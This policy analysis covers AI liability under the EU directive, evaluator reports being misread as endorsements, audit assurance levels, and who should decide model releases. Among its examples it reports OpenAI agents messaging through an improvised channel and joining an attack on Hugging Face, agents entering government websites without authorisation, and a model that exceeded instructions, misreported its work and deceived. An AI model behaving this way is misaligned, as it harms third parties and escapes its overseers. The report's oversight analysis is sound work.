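### The developer's liability under the new EU directive

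Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The directive expressly includes software and AI systems, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers only products that reach the market after that date, so GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, appears to fall outside it unless OpenAI later modifies the model substantially.

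Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. For software, the manufacturer is the developer. The maker of a defective component is also liable, which could include a company whose general-purpose model goes into somebody else's product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Distributors and online platforms are liable in narrower circumstances. The directive does not include notified bodies or other evaluators among the liable parties, and leaves claims against them to national law.

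The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Most systems in the AI Act's Annex III are more likely to cause other kinds of harm. If recruitment software wrongly rejects an applicant, or loan software wrongly refuses a borrower, that person usually cannot claim under the directive.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped the rejected applicant bring a claim based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The applicant must rely on ordinary national rules about fault, or on laws against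 discrimination and the misuse of personal data.

### One patient and three possible defendants

In an invented case set in 2029, a hospital in Nantes uses a program to look for tumours in chest X-rays. The program misses one in a patient's lung, and doctors find it 14 months later, when it is much harder to treat. It turns out the program works badly on images from one older type of scanner.

The developer had a certificate from a notified body and had also invited a non-profit research group to test the program on 2,000 images, none of which came from the older scanner. The group found no serious weakness and published a report saying so.

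#### The developer

The patient would sue the developer first. The judge can order the developer to disclose its test records, including any outside evaluator's report it holds, and a confidentiality agreement would not normally prevent this. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the program was defective. If the case is too technical for the patient to prove a defect or a causal link, the court can presume either one if she shows that it is likely.

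The developer signed the declaration of conformity on its own responsibility, so the certificate does not protect it. Nor can it reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the notified body. It could escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence. But existing knowledge was enough to test the system on images from a common scanner. The developer's best defence is probably that the tumour was already too advanced for an earlier diagnosis to help.

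#### The notified body

To win against the notified body, the patient would have to prove that it was careless. Suppose the technical documentation listed eight types of scanner, but the data log contained images from only seven, and the notified body's reviewer had checked the log. This closely resembles PIP's missing gel, and a French court could well find the notified body at fault. If the developer had instead forged images from the eighth scanner, and nothing else looked wrong, the patient would probably lose.

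This claim would matter most if the developer had gone bankrupt, as PIP did. The AI Act requires a notified body to have "appropriate" liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability or carries out the assessment itself. The Act sets no minimum amount, so an insurer could offer a policy with a low cap, as PIP's insurer did, and the notifying authority would have to notice that the cover was inadequate.

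#### The research group

The patient's weakest claim would be against the research group. No law required the group to test the program, and it couldn't have kept the program off the market. Unlike the aircraft inspector in *Perrett*, the group did not issue a document that the developer needed. In Germany, the patient could not rely on the Bundesgerichtshof's 2020 ruling, because it depended on duties in the medical device law. She might have a better chance in France, where the civil code has a general rule that people must repair the damage their fault causes.

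Even in France, she would have to prove that the group was careless and that a better report would have changed the outcome. If the group had stated clearly that it tested seven types of scanner, leaving out the eighth might not count as careless. A warning might also have made no difference, because the developer might have ignored it or the hospital might never have seen it.

American law could be more favourable to the patient. In many states, someone who takes on safety work for another person and does it carelessly can be liable for physical harm to a third party, for instance if the carelessness increased the danger or somebody relied on the work. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a federal court in Delaware used this principle to let a claim proceed against Underwriters' Laboratories, a testing organisation that had approved a fire extinguisher that exploded.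 If the hospital had bought the program because of the group's report, the patient could argue that this reliance was enough.

| | Developer | Notified body | Research group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | Product Liability Directive | National tort law | National tort law |
| Must the patient prove carelessness? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strongest defence | An earlier diagnosis would not have helped | Nothing it saw looked wrong | It had no control over the release and stated what it had tested |
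| Who would pay | The developer or its insurer | Probably its compulsory insurer | The group, unless it chose to buy insurance |

### Careful evaluators or cautious reports

The Bundesgerichtshof's point about incentives applies even more strongly to voluntary evaluators. Under the terms OpenAI published in 2025, an evaluator could breach its contract by revealing too much, but if injured people have no claim, it risks nothing in court by testing too little. The pollution auditors in Gujarat became more accurate after someone began checking their work and paying them for accuracy, so evaluators probably wouldn't ignore the prospect of a large claim. But a lawsuit comes only after somebody has been hurt, perhaps years later, and evaluators would be penalized for missed dangers but not for false alarms. They could respond by warning about everything, and developers would soon stop listening.

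Liability could also lead evaluators to examine less. The French case against TÜV depended on records that its auditors had checked. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) describes the 2018 ruling as also relying on what the auditors had stated they checked. A lawyer might reasonably advise an evaluator to open fewer files and list fewer of them in its report. That would particularly damage embedded assessments.

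A notified body has less room to narrow its report, because the law specifies much of what it must examine. It also charges for its work, must carry insurance, and can keep a product off the market. These are good reasons to make it liable when it ignores an obvious warning. TÜV Rheinland has survived more than a decade of litigation, which suggests that such liability need not drive large firms out of business.

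By contrast, one claim on the scale of PIP's could destroy a small non-profit, though it can avoid the risk by refusing the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted "safe harbours" that would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, without creating a gap in liability. They also want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, since evaluators can't plan around cover that may disappear. The protection from safe harbours would depend heavily on who defined best practice. If the standard required only a short list of easy tests, evaluators could follow it and miss the same faults every time.

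For voluntary evaluators, narrow liability seems more sensible than either full liability or complete immunity. An evaluator would not owe damages merely for missing a fault, but it could owe them for inventing results or ignoring clear evidence of danger. Some confidentiality agreements would also have to change. Otherwise, an evaluator that found a serious danger might face a claim from the injured if it told only the developer, or from the developer if it warned the people at risk.

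## How evidence comes to be read as endorsement

A court deciding whether an evaluator was careless would read the evaluator's report closely, but most other people see only a line in an announcement about outside testing. Some will take that line as an *endorsement*, a sign that the evaluator considers the model safe or approves of its release, though outside evaluators of AI models rarely say either.

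### Four statements about GPT-5

METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 illustrates four statements that readers can easily confuse. The findings in the table come from METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

| Statement | In the case of GPT-5 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders tested the system | METR tested GPT-5 before release | What they tested for, and what they found |
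| The test gave this result | An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating | What the result means outside the test |
| The evidence supports this claim | GPT-5 was probably not doing badly on purpose | Other dangers, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| The system is safe | METR did not conclude this | |

METR had four weeks with GPT-5 before its release. METR wrote that it had not assessed GPT-5's alignment or the risks from misuse, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the model's ability to persuade people, or its widespread use in society. Anyone who cites METR's work as proof that GPT-5 is safe has to ignore these omissions.

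A reader can move from the claim at the top of the table to the one at the bottom in small steps. Many people assume that a tested model passed, although a measurement such as a time horizon has no pass mark. They may then forget the test conditions, such as whether the safeguards were on. Finally, they treat a result about one danger as if it covered all of them. A hurried reader may go straight from the top claim to the bottom one.

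Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole company by the part an auditor examined. An auditor might find that a company controls its public chatbot well, while its staff use a riskier model that nobody mentioned. The company might add a new tool or loosen a filter after the test. Components that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. And if thieves can steal the model's weights, they can run it without any of the safeguards the auditor tested. In each case the auditor's finding is true but gives a misleading picture of the company as a whole.

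### How companies and journalists describe the tests

Anthropic described outside tests of Claude Opus 5.5 as "consistent with" its own judgment that the model was far from able to replace its research staff, though METR had not set out to check the model against the company's thresholds. Consistency is weak evidence, because a test that was too easy to reveal the ability would also have produced consistent findings. Readers would need to know how likely the results were to be different if Anthropic had been wrong. Anthropic's wording also puts the evaluators' work beside the company's conclusion, so a reader may attribute the conclusion to both the evaluators and Anthropic.

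News reports can exaggerate either danger or safety. Constantin's headline that GPT-6.2 Astra "blew through" the UK's hardest cyber test did not mention that the model's safeguards were off, so a reader could easily conclude that anyone with a ChatGPT account can now break into a company. Stan's headline about the White House deadlines described AI companies hiring auditors to "monitor model safety". That sounds more reassuring than the plan itself, which had no date for finishing an audit.

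Companies can also get credit just for being tested. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine AI companies, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". Three of the six indicators in that category concern outside testing or review. This is reasonable, because the index grades companies' behavior, and a company that invites testers deserves some credit even if they find problems. But OpenAI's grade in the category was only C+, the same as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, so someone who hears that OpenAI leads on risk assessment might assume its grade was higher.

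### What METR and the UK institute said about their own work

In 2024 METR clarified that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described its work on them as research collaborations or informal pilots of what an audit might involve. All of the work was under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that the results would inform the decision to release the models. METR also thought it had too little access for a proper evaluation.

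People had understandably thought otherwise. METR had published a report on the two models in March 2023, when very few outsiders were testing for dangerous abilities before release. From the outside, an unpaid pilot and an audit look much alike, because in both cases independent experts get early access and then the model comes out. METR's website doesn't make the difference obvious. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists the 2023 work alongside the evaluation reports for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5, with the same label, "Partnership".

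The clarification does not describe METR's more recent work well. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced regular assessments of whether the leading AI companies together pose a significant near-term risk of losing control of their systems. METR now describes some of its projects with companies as ones "that the public might rely on to understand risks". An organisation that invites the public to rely on its work has to take more care over what people will infer from it than one running a private pilot.

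The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) addressed the question more generally in *Early lessons*, which it wrote before February 2025. AISI called the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to act as certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. It also warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. But *Early lessons* also lists support for public confidence among the benefits of independent testing. These positions are compatible only if the public becomes more confident about what AISI tested and no more confident about the rest, which is hard to achieve.

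AISI's December 2026 report on the Astra models fits its earlier caution, because it supported only a claim about what the models can do. Others in the field still aim for certification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expects independent testers to help turn safety research into "objective testing reports, certification schemes" and practical support for industry. The same laboratory may issue both a test report and a certificate, but the certificate requires somebody to decide what is good enough.

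### What people think auditors do

Accountants have worried about a similar misunderstanding since at least 1974. They use the term *expectation gap* for the difference between what auditors do and what the public expects of them.

*Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), published by the international accountancy body ACCA, reports a survey of 1,000 people in each of 11 countries. Given four descriptions of an auditor's job, only 34% of people chose the right one, that an auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are true and fair and free of material mistakes. In Britain only 25% did, the same as would be expected from random guessing. The question was rather hard, because the wrong answers were close to the right one. More troublingly, 55% agreed that companies wouldn't fail if auditors did their job properly, although an auditor can give a sound opinion on the accounts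 of a company with a hopeless business model.

Even investors can be unsure what an auditor has examined. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020) reviews several decades of research, mostly surveys. In a 2012 American survey, many investors wrongly thought that auditors had checked information outside the financial statements. In another, from 1994, 71% of investors wanted absolute assurance that accounts contained no material misstatement due to fraud, which no auditor can give.

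A 1993 study in New Zealand attributed only 34% of the gap to unreasonable public expectations. It attributed 50% to standards that required less of auditors than people could reasonably expect, and 16% to work that people thought fell below the existing standards. ACCA also admits that some accountants have used the public's ignorance as an excuse to resist change. If people expect outside testers to look for every serious danger in an AI model, part of the remedy may be to test for more dangers.

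These surveys can't show how many people misread a system card. The people who read system cards probably know more about AI than the average person knows about auditing. But the misunderstanding of audits has survived decades of standard wording and settled rules, and AI evaluators don't have either yet. Auditors also give an overall opinion on the accounts, while most AI evaluators give no overall opinion on the model, so a reader who assumes there is one is more mistaken than someone who reads too much into an auditor's opinion.

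### Websites with a seal of trust

In the early 2000s, many websites displayed seals from organisations such as TRUSTe to reassure visitors that they could safely share their personal details. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with seals were more trustworthy than those without.

Edelman compared the membership lists of two certifiers with data from the company SiteAdvisor on about half a million of the most popular websites. SiteAdvisor's software automatically visited sites, gave each one a fresh email address, and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

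| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. Complex sites have more ways to fail tests of trustworthiness and may be more likely to seek a seal, but the difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

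A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these rates should have become more suspicious on seeing the seal.

Edelman's explanation is *adverse selection*: dubious sites have the most to gain from looking respectable, so they will buy a seal if it is easy to get. TRUSTe relied largely on what sites said about themselves, and the sites paid it up to $7,999 a year. It had revoked two certifications in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 had led it to require a change. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, and its members did slightly better than average, although only three were bad sites, so the difference could be chance. Its stricter checks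 also made it slow, and it had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. It also disputed some of Edelman's examples, saying that two of the four companies he had singled out were no longer in its programme and a third had appeared on its list by mistake. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But TRUSTe's main point makes the seal look worse as a guide for the public, because its rules covered privacy policies and did not restrict spyware or junk mail. A site could follow the rules and still infect its visitors' computers. Many visitors probably misunderstood what the seal certified.

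The numbers don't apply to AI. METR and AISI don't sell seals, and they publish findings that are unwelcome to developers. A heavily tested AI model may well be more dangerous than an untested one, but mainly because evaluators focus on the most capable models. TRUSTe's experience is more relevant to any future market in quick AI certificates. Companies that need an auditor by the end of December have a reason to pick a fast, undemanding one, and the careful auditors may be as overbooked as BBBOnLine was. The CE marking carries a similar risk, since it looks like an official seal even when the provider assessed its own system.

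### Whether disclaimers work

Evaluators can try to reduce the risk that readers take their evidence as endorsement by writing down what they did not do, as METR did for GPT-5, but experiments with auditors' reports suggest that this helps less than one would hope.

Gold, Gronewold and Pott (2012), in *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap*, gave German auditors and users of accounts a summary of a company's accounts and an auditor's report. Some saw only the auditor's opinion, while others also saw the standard explanations of what auditors and managers are each responsible for. Auditors and users disagreed about the auditor's responsibilities, and the explanations did not narrow this gap. Coram and Wang (2020) tested adding a description of the matters the auditor had found most important. It made no difference to the gap overall, and on some measures of how reliable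 the accounts seemed, the gap grew.

Quick's review also includes more encouraging results from British experiments, in which longer reports corrected people's views on the points they covered. But in one experiment, with MBA students, a longer report also raised expectations about things it did not mention. A tester who carefully explains the limits of a hacking test might therefore leave readers more confident that the system is safe from biological misuse, even if the report never mentions it. Naming the dangers that nobody tested for, as METR did, should reduce that problem.

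All these experiments gave people the report to read. In practice, as Britain's competition authority observed, most people never read an auditor's opinion, and they probably won't read a disclaimer on page 90 of a system card either. Evaluators therefore need to influence the sentence about their work that people repeat.

### Better sentences, and a right to correct bad ones

Developers can help keep evidence from being read as endorsement by naming the claim that the evaluator tested, as OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to do. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic could have written that METR collected evidence about the model's research abilities, that METR did not check the model against Anthropic's thresholds, and that Anthropic drew the conclusion itself. This wording would be only slightly longer than the original and much harder to misread.

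Evaluators can also disclose what they could not see, and Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI now allows it to do so. After METR published its GPT-5 report, Sato, who works at METR, listed what the report had left out: details of METR's checklist for OpenAI, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. Sato added that none of this affected the conclusions. Such a list lets readers judge for themselves whether the gaps matter. Any refusal of access belongs in the summary, where people will see it.

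Developers usually get to check an evaluator's text for errors before publication. Evaluators could ask for the same right to check what developers write about them, and for permission to publish corrections that the developer cannot block. Without that permission, an evaluator might be unable to explain why a description was wrong. Under one set of OpenAI's 2025 terms, an evaluator would need written consent to cite its own results. A correction two weeks after a launch will reach far fewer people than the launch did, but if the evaluator saw the wording a few days beforehand, most disputes would probably end with a small edit.

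Such a right could cause trouble if evaluators used it to argue about the release itself, so it would work best if it covered only what the evaluator did and concluded. The developer could still disagree with the findings, as long as it did so under its own name.

### Grading how much an audit can show

As a more systematic remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts they made in January 2026.

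| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit could still miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with one system, mostly through an API, plus some internal information | Abilities that are hard to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000; possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, samples of training logs and staff interviews | Problems in areas it did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
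| AAL-3, high | Several years, full access to the models, and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. A typical conclusion is that the auditor found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. METR's four weeks with GPT-5, helped by OpenAI's answers to a checklist, would probably be roughly at this level.

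An auditor at AAL-2 repeats some of the company's tests, which should expose cherry-picked results. It also checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using. It could conclude that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. Apollo's work inside OpenAI resembles this level in some ways, though with tighter limits on interviews.

AAL-3 would let auditors watch major decisions as the company makes them and confirm that it had not secretly trained another large model. Funding for the audits would have to come from someone other than the company. At AAL-4, the auditors would assume that the company might be using all its resources to cheat them. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses of this level such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading-edge AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for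 the most advanced companies.

Audit levels such as AAL-3 would make it harder to present three weeks of testing as a thorough investigation. But because they grade the audit rather than the system, an auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. A company that advertised "AAL-3" without the auditor's conclusion would encourage people to read the level as a safety score.

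Some evidence also exists on how readers understand such grades. Auditors of companies' environmental reports already offer "limited" and "reasonable" assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor does much less work and reports only that nothing came to its attention to suggest a serious error. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) showed 117 MBA students and 110 experienced auditors an invented company's report on its water use, with one grade or the other, and asked how confident they were in the report.

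The students trusted the report less when it had only limited assurance, so they understood which grade was better, but they still trusted it significantly more than the auditors did. With reasonable assurance, the two groups' trust did not differ significantly. Everyone had to answer questions about the grade correctly before continuing, so inattention doesn't explain the result. Ordinary readers, who face no such check, might do worse. The auditors' confidence is only a benchmark, and they could have been too pessimistic.

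People put too much trust in the lowest grade, which is a problem for AI because most audits would get that grade at first. AAL-1 even has the same name, "limited assurance". A short list of what the audit could have missed, placed beside the grade, might help more than the grade alone, but the experiments on disclaimers are a reason to test this first.

### Whether silence amounts to approval

Some people will object that this attention to wording excuses evaluators too easily. In their view, an evaluator that keeps testing models, lets companies mention its name and never calls anything unsafe is lending those companies its reputation, because readers will assume it would have spoken up if it had found something alarming.

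How much readers can infer from an evaluator's silence depends on how likely the evaluator was to warn them about a dangerous model. Suppose 20 out of 100 models are dangerous, and an evaluator publicly warns about 16 of them and none of the safe ones. Of the 84 models it stays silent about, 4 are dangerous, so the chance that one of these models is dangerous is about 5%, down from 20%. If the evaluator never calls any model unsafe, readers learn nothing from its silence, and the chance stays at 20%. But most readers don't know which kind of evaluator they are dealing with.

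Evaluators can reasonably reply that they often lack both the knowledge and the authority to say whether a system is safe. If an evaluator began calling some models unsafe, people would be more justified in treating its silence about the others as approval, even though it might have tested them for only three days.

An evaluator can refuse to call a system safe or unsafe and still say plainly that a developer is wrong, as METR did with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2025) had viewed Anthropic's sabotage report more favourably, judging the evidence reasonably complete, and the later criticism makes that earlier approval more credible. If an evaluator publishes unfavourable findings as readily as favourable ones, readers can interpret what it leaves unsaid. It should also announce in advance which questions it will answer, so that readers don't assume a missing answer is favourable.

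In extreme cases, it would be absurd for an evaluator to refuse to judge whether a system is acceptable. If the account assistant gave away medical records on every second attempt, the evaluator would not need a theory of acceptable risk to say that nobody should use it. If a result exceeded any limit a sensible person might set, an evaluator that reported only the percentage would be using its method as an excuse not to judge.

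## Whether the company, the assessor or a public authority should decide

Most decisions about AI models are harder than rejecting an assistant that leaks medical records half the time, so it matters who makes them. The company that built the system usually decides now, but an outside assessor or a public authority could decide instead.

Whoever decides needs to know the system well, have reasons to judge it fairly, answer for mistakes, and act quickly enough for the decision to be useful.

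| | Company | Private assessor | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Best on the model and its safeguards | As good as its access | As good as its legal powers and staff; best on secret threats |
| Incentive to judge fairly | Profits from release | Usually wants the company's business | No profit from release, but open to political pressure and more afraid of disasters than delays |
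| Answerability | To courts, regulators and customers, up to what it can pay | To whoever licenses it; uncertain in court | To legislators, courts and voters; seldom pays damages |
| Speed | Days or weeks | Weeks or months | Days in an emergency, months for a full review |

### The argument for leaving it to the company

The case for the company runs as follows:

1. Whoever decides must understand the model, its safeguards and how people will use it.
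2. Only the company has all of this information.
3. Only the company can act on the decision at once, by changing a safeguard or switching the model off.
4. If the company gets it wrong, courts, regulators and customers can make it pay.
5. So the company should decide.

The second premise is largely true, but partly because companies limit what everyone else can see. Companies can also know less about their own models than the premise assumes. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reports that OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages through an improvised channel since May, and that around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had better access to the facts than anyone else, but it took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had announced the break-in.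 The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on the tests involved.

The third premise is true but doesn't support the conclusion, because someone else could make the decision even though the company has to carry it out. For example, only a pilot can make a plane take off, but air traffic controllers can refuse permission.

The fourth premise holds for ordinary harm but fails when the harm is more than the company could pay for. Suppose that releasing a model now instead of next year would earn a company $1 billion, with a 1% chance of an accident that costs other people $300 billion. The expected harm is $3 billion, so society would expect to lose more than the company gains. But a company worth $50 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, and it still expects to profit from the release. Its managers may care about more than money,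 but the threat of having to pay will not stop them.

The main objection is still that the company profits from release. Even developers partly accept this. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. A company that holds a model back also can't be sure its competitors will do the same.

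### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI has shown that a company will sometimes withhold its own model on safety grounds. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) adds that it went beyond its instructions without checking back.

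This counts in the company's favour. OpenAI's own staff found the problem, and OpenAI gave up a launch planned for the following month without needing a regulator to order it.

It was not a very hard test, though. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI also had some commercial reason to delay the release. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and after OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. The delay was also short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

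A harder case would be a model that customers love but that endangers other people. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released despite its Critical rating, was closer to that. OpenAI may have been right to release the model, but it stood to earn revenue from that decision.

### A committee that may not think about profit

OpenAI has an internal body that is supposed to deal with this conflict. When the company restructured in October 2025, its original non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new for-profit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on conditions. Several of them concern the Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit's board, whose powers the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out:

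- A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over what the corporation does about safety and security.
- The committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- On these matters, its members and the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not what stockholders stand to gain.
- Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the corporation but can attend all its board meetings.

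The arrangement is clever in principle, because it keeps the decision close to the people who know the system while ensuring that those who can stop a release have no profit motive. The committee has also used its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, that it had formally asked for delays twice and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said there had been no pushback.

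Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do the whole job. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security".

The committee's parent board also overlaps heavily with the corporation's. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports a condition that, within a year, at least two of the parent board's directors, including Kolter, must not sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI met it in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. As the critical website *OpenAI Report Card* points out, that is two directors out of 11. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Directors who sit on both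 boards can't set aside the corporation's stock price when they meet as the parent board, even if the law requires them to.

It is also unclear who decides when the committee does nothing. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the leadership approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, while the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". If the committee must approve each release, its inaction should block the release, but if it only oversees, the release can go ahead. That version also contained no safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI instead improvised them for Astra. A committee will find it hard to use a power to reject releases if nobody has written down what it should check.

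Neither the Associated Press nor Stanciuc mentions the committee in reporting on GPT-6.1 Astra. If the company's staff held the model back without being asked, that reflects well on the staff, but it is not evidence of how the committee would act in a dispute with them.

### Private assessors with a public licence

Some people would rather give the decision to private assessors and have the state supervise them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed an influential version called "regulatory markets". The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of some risk, and license private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes. Each AI company would have to buy services from one of these regulators, which would write the detailed rules and check that the company follows them. If a private regulator's clients kept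 causing harm, the government would take away its licence.

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a similar but voluntary scheme. It would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers' models. The bill at first called these bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", but supporters now usually call them independent verification organisations. To encourage developers to seek certification, the bill offered them legal protection if somebody sued over an injury or damaged property. The bill stalled in the legislature, and SB 53, which California did pass, offers no such protection.

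Specialist assessors could learn faster than a government department, and they could hire people a civil service can't afford. Several could work at once, so a backlog at one wouldn't have to delay a release. They could also adapt their tests as models changed, without waiting for a new law.

But a developer that can choose its certifier will be tempted to choose a lenient one, as the factories in Gujarat did with their auditors. The legal protection makes the temptation greater, because a certificate could then help the developer avoid paying damages. A complete defence would increase the temptation more than a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, because a victim could try to rebut the presumption, while a complete defence would block the claim even if the certifier had been careless.

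If a certified model helps an attacker shut down a hospital's computers, the developer can say that an approved body judged the model acceptable. The certifier can say that it checked the developer's plan against the agreed criteria, and that the developer chose to release the model. The state can say that it only licensed the certifier. A patient harmed in the attack might find that nobody had accepted responsibility for deciding that the model was safe enough to release.

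Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower role for private assessors. Auditors would verify a company's claims and check its practices against standards, but they would not decide whether a model should go on sale. An "auditor of auditors" would supervise them, modelled on the board that the United States set up to oversee company auditors after the Enron scandal. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. An audit's findings would lapse automatically when their main assumptions stopped being true, which suits software that changes every week.

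In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law that includes a yearly private audit of large developers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that this audit would test whether a company had followed its own framework, not whether its reports were complete. Khan also questions whether private assessors are needed. With only about five leading developers, a government-run service could be quicker to set up and more independent than a new industry.

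### How drug regulators do it

Drug approval is the best-known system in which the maker supplies the evidence and a public authority decides. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people first sends its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. The company then pays for the trials, usually in three phases that move from small groups of people to hundreds or thousands. When it applies for approval, it submits the trial data as well as its own conclusions. The FDA's doctors and statisticians reanalyse the data, and its inspectors may visit the clinics that collected it. The agency then weighs the drug's benefits against its risks for a particular use and approves or refuses it.

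The company pays the regulator more than $4 million for a full application, but it can't take the application to a rival agency, and it pays the same whether or not the regulator approves.

Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objected. In 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. She was still asking when doctors in Europe connected the drug with severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the agency's approval before selling a new drug, and to provide good evidence that it worked.

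A regulator can also decide badly. In 2020 the FDA asked 11 outside advisers about aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug whose two main trials had given conflicting results. None of them agreed that the favourable trial could be the primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it anyway in 2021, on the different ground that it reduced a protein in the brain. Three advisers resigned, Congress investigated, and the manufacturer later discontinued the drug. But because the advisers' vote was separate from the FDA's decision, it was clear that the FDA had overruled them and that they had not endorsed the drug.

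AI would be harder to regulate this way than drugs are. A model can change after approval, and people try to trick it, neither of which is true of a drug. Most of a drug's risk falls on patients who have agreed to take it, but a model that is good at hacking can endanger people who have never used it. The FDA aims to finish a standard drug review about ten months after accepting an application. OpenAI now releases models so quickly that it would often replace one before a review that long ended.

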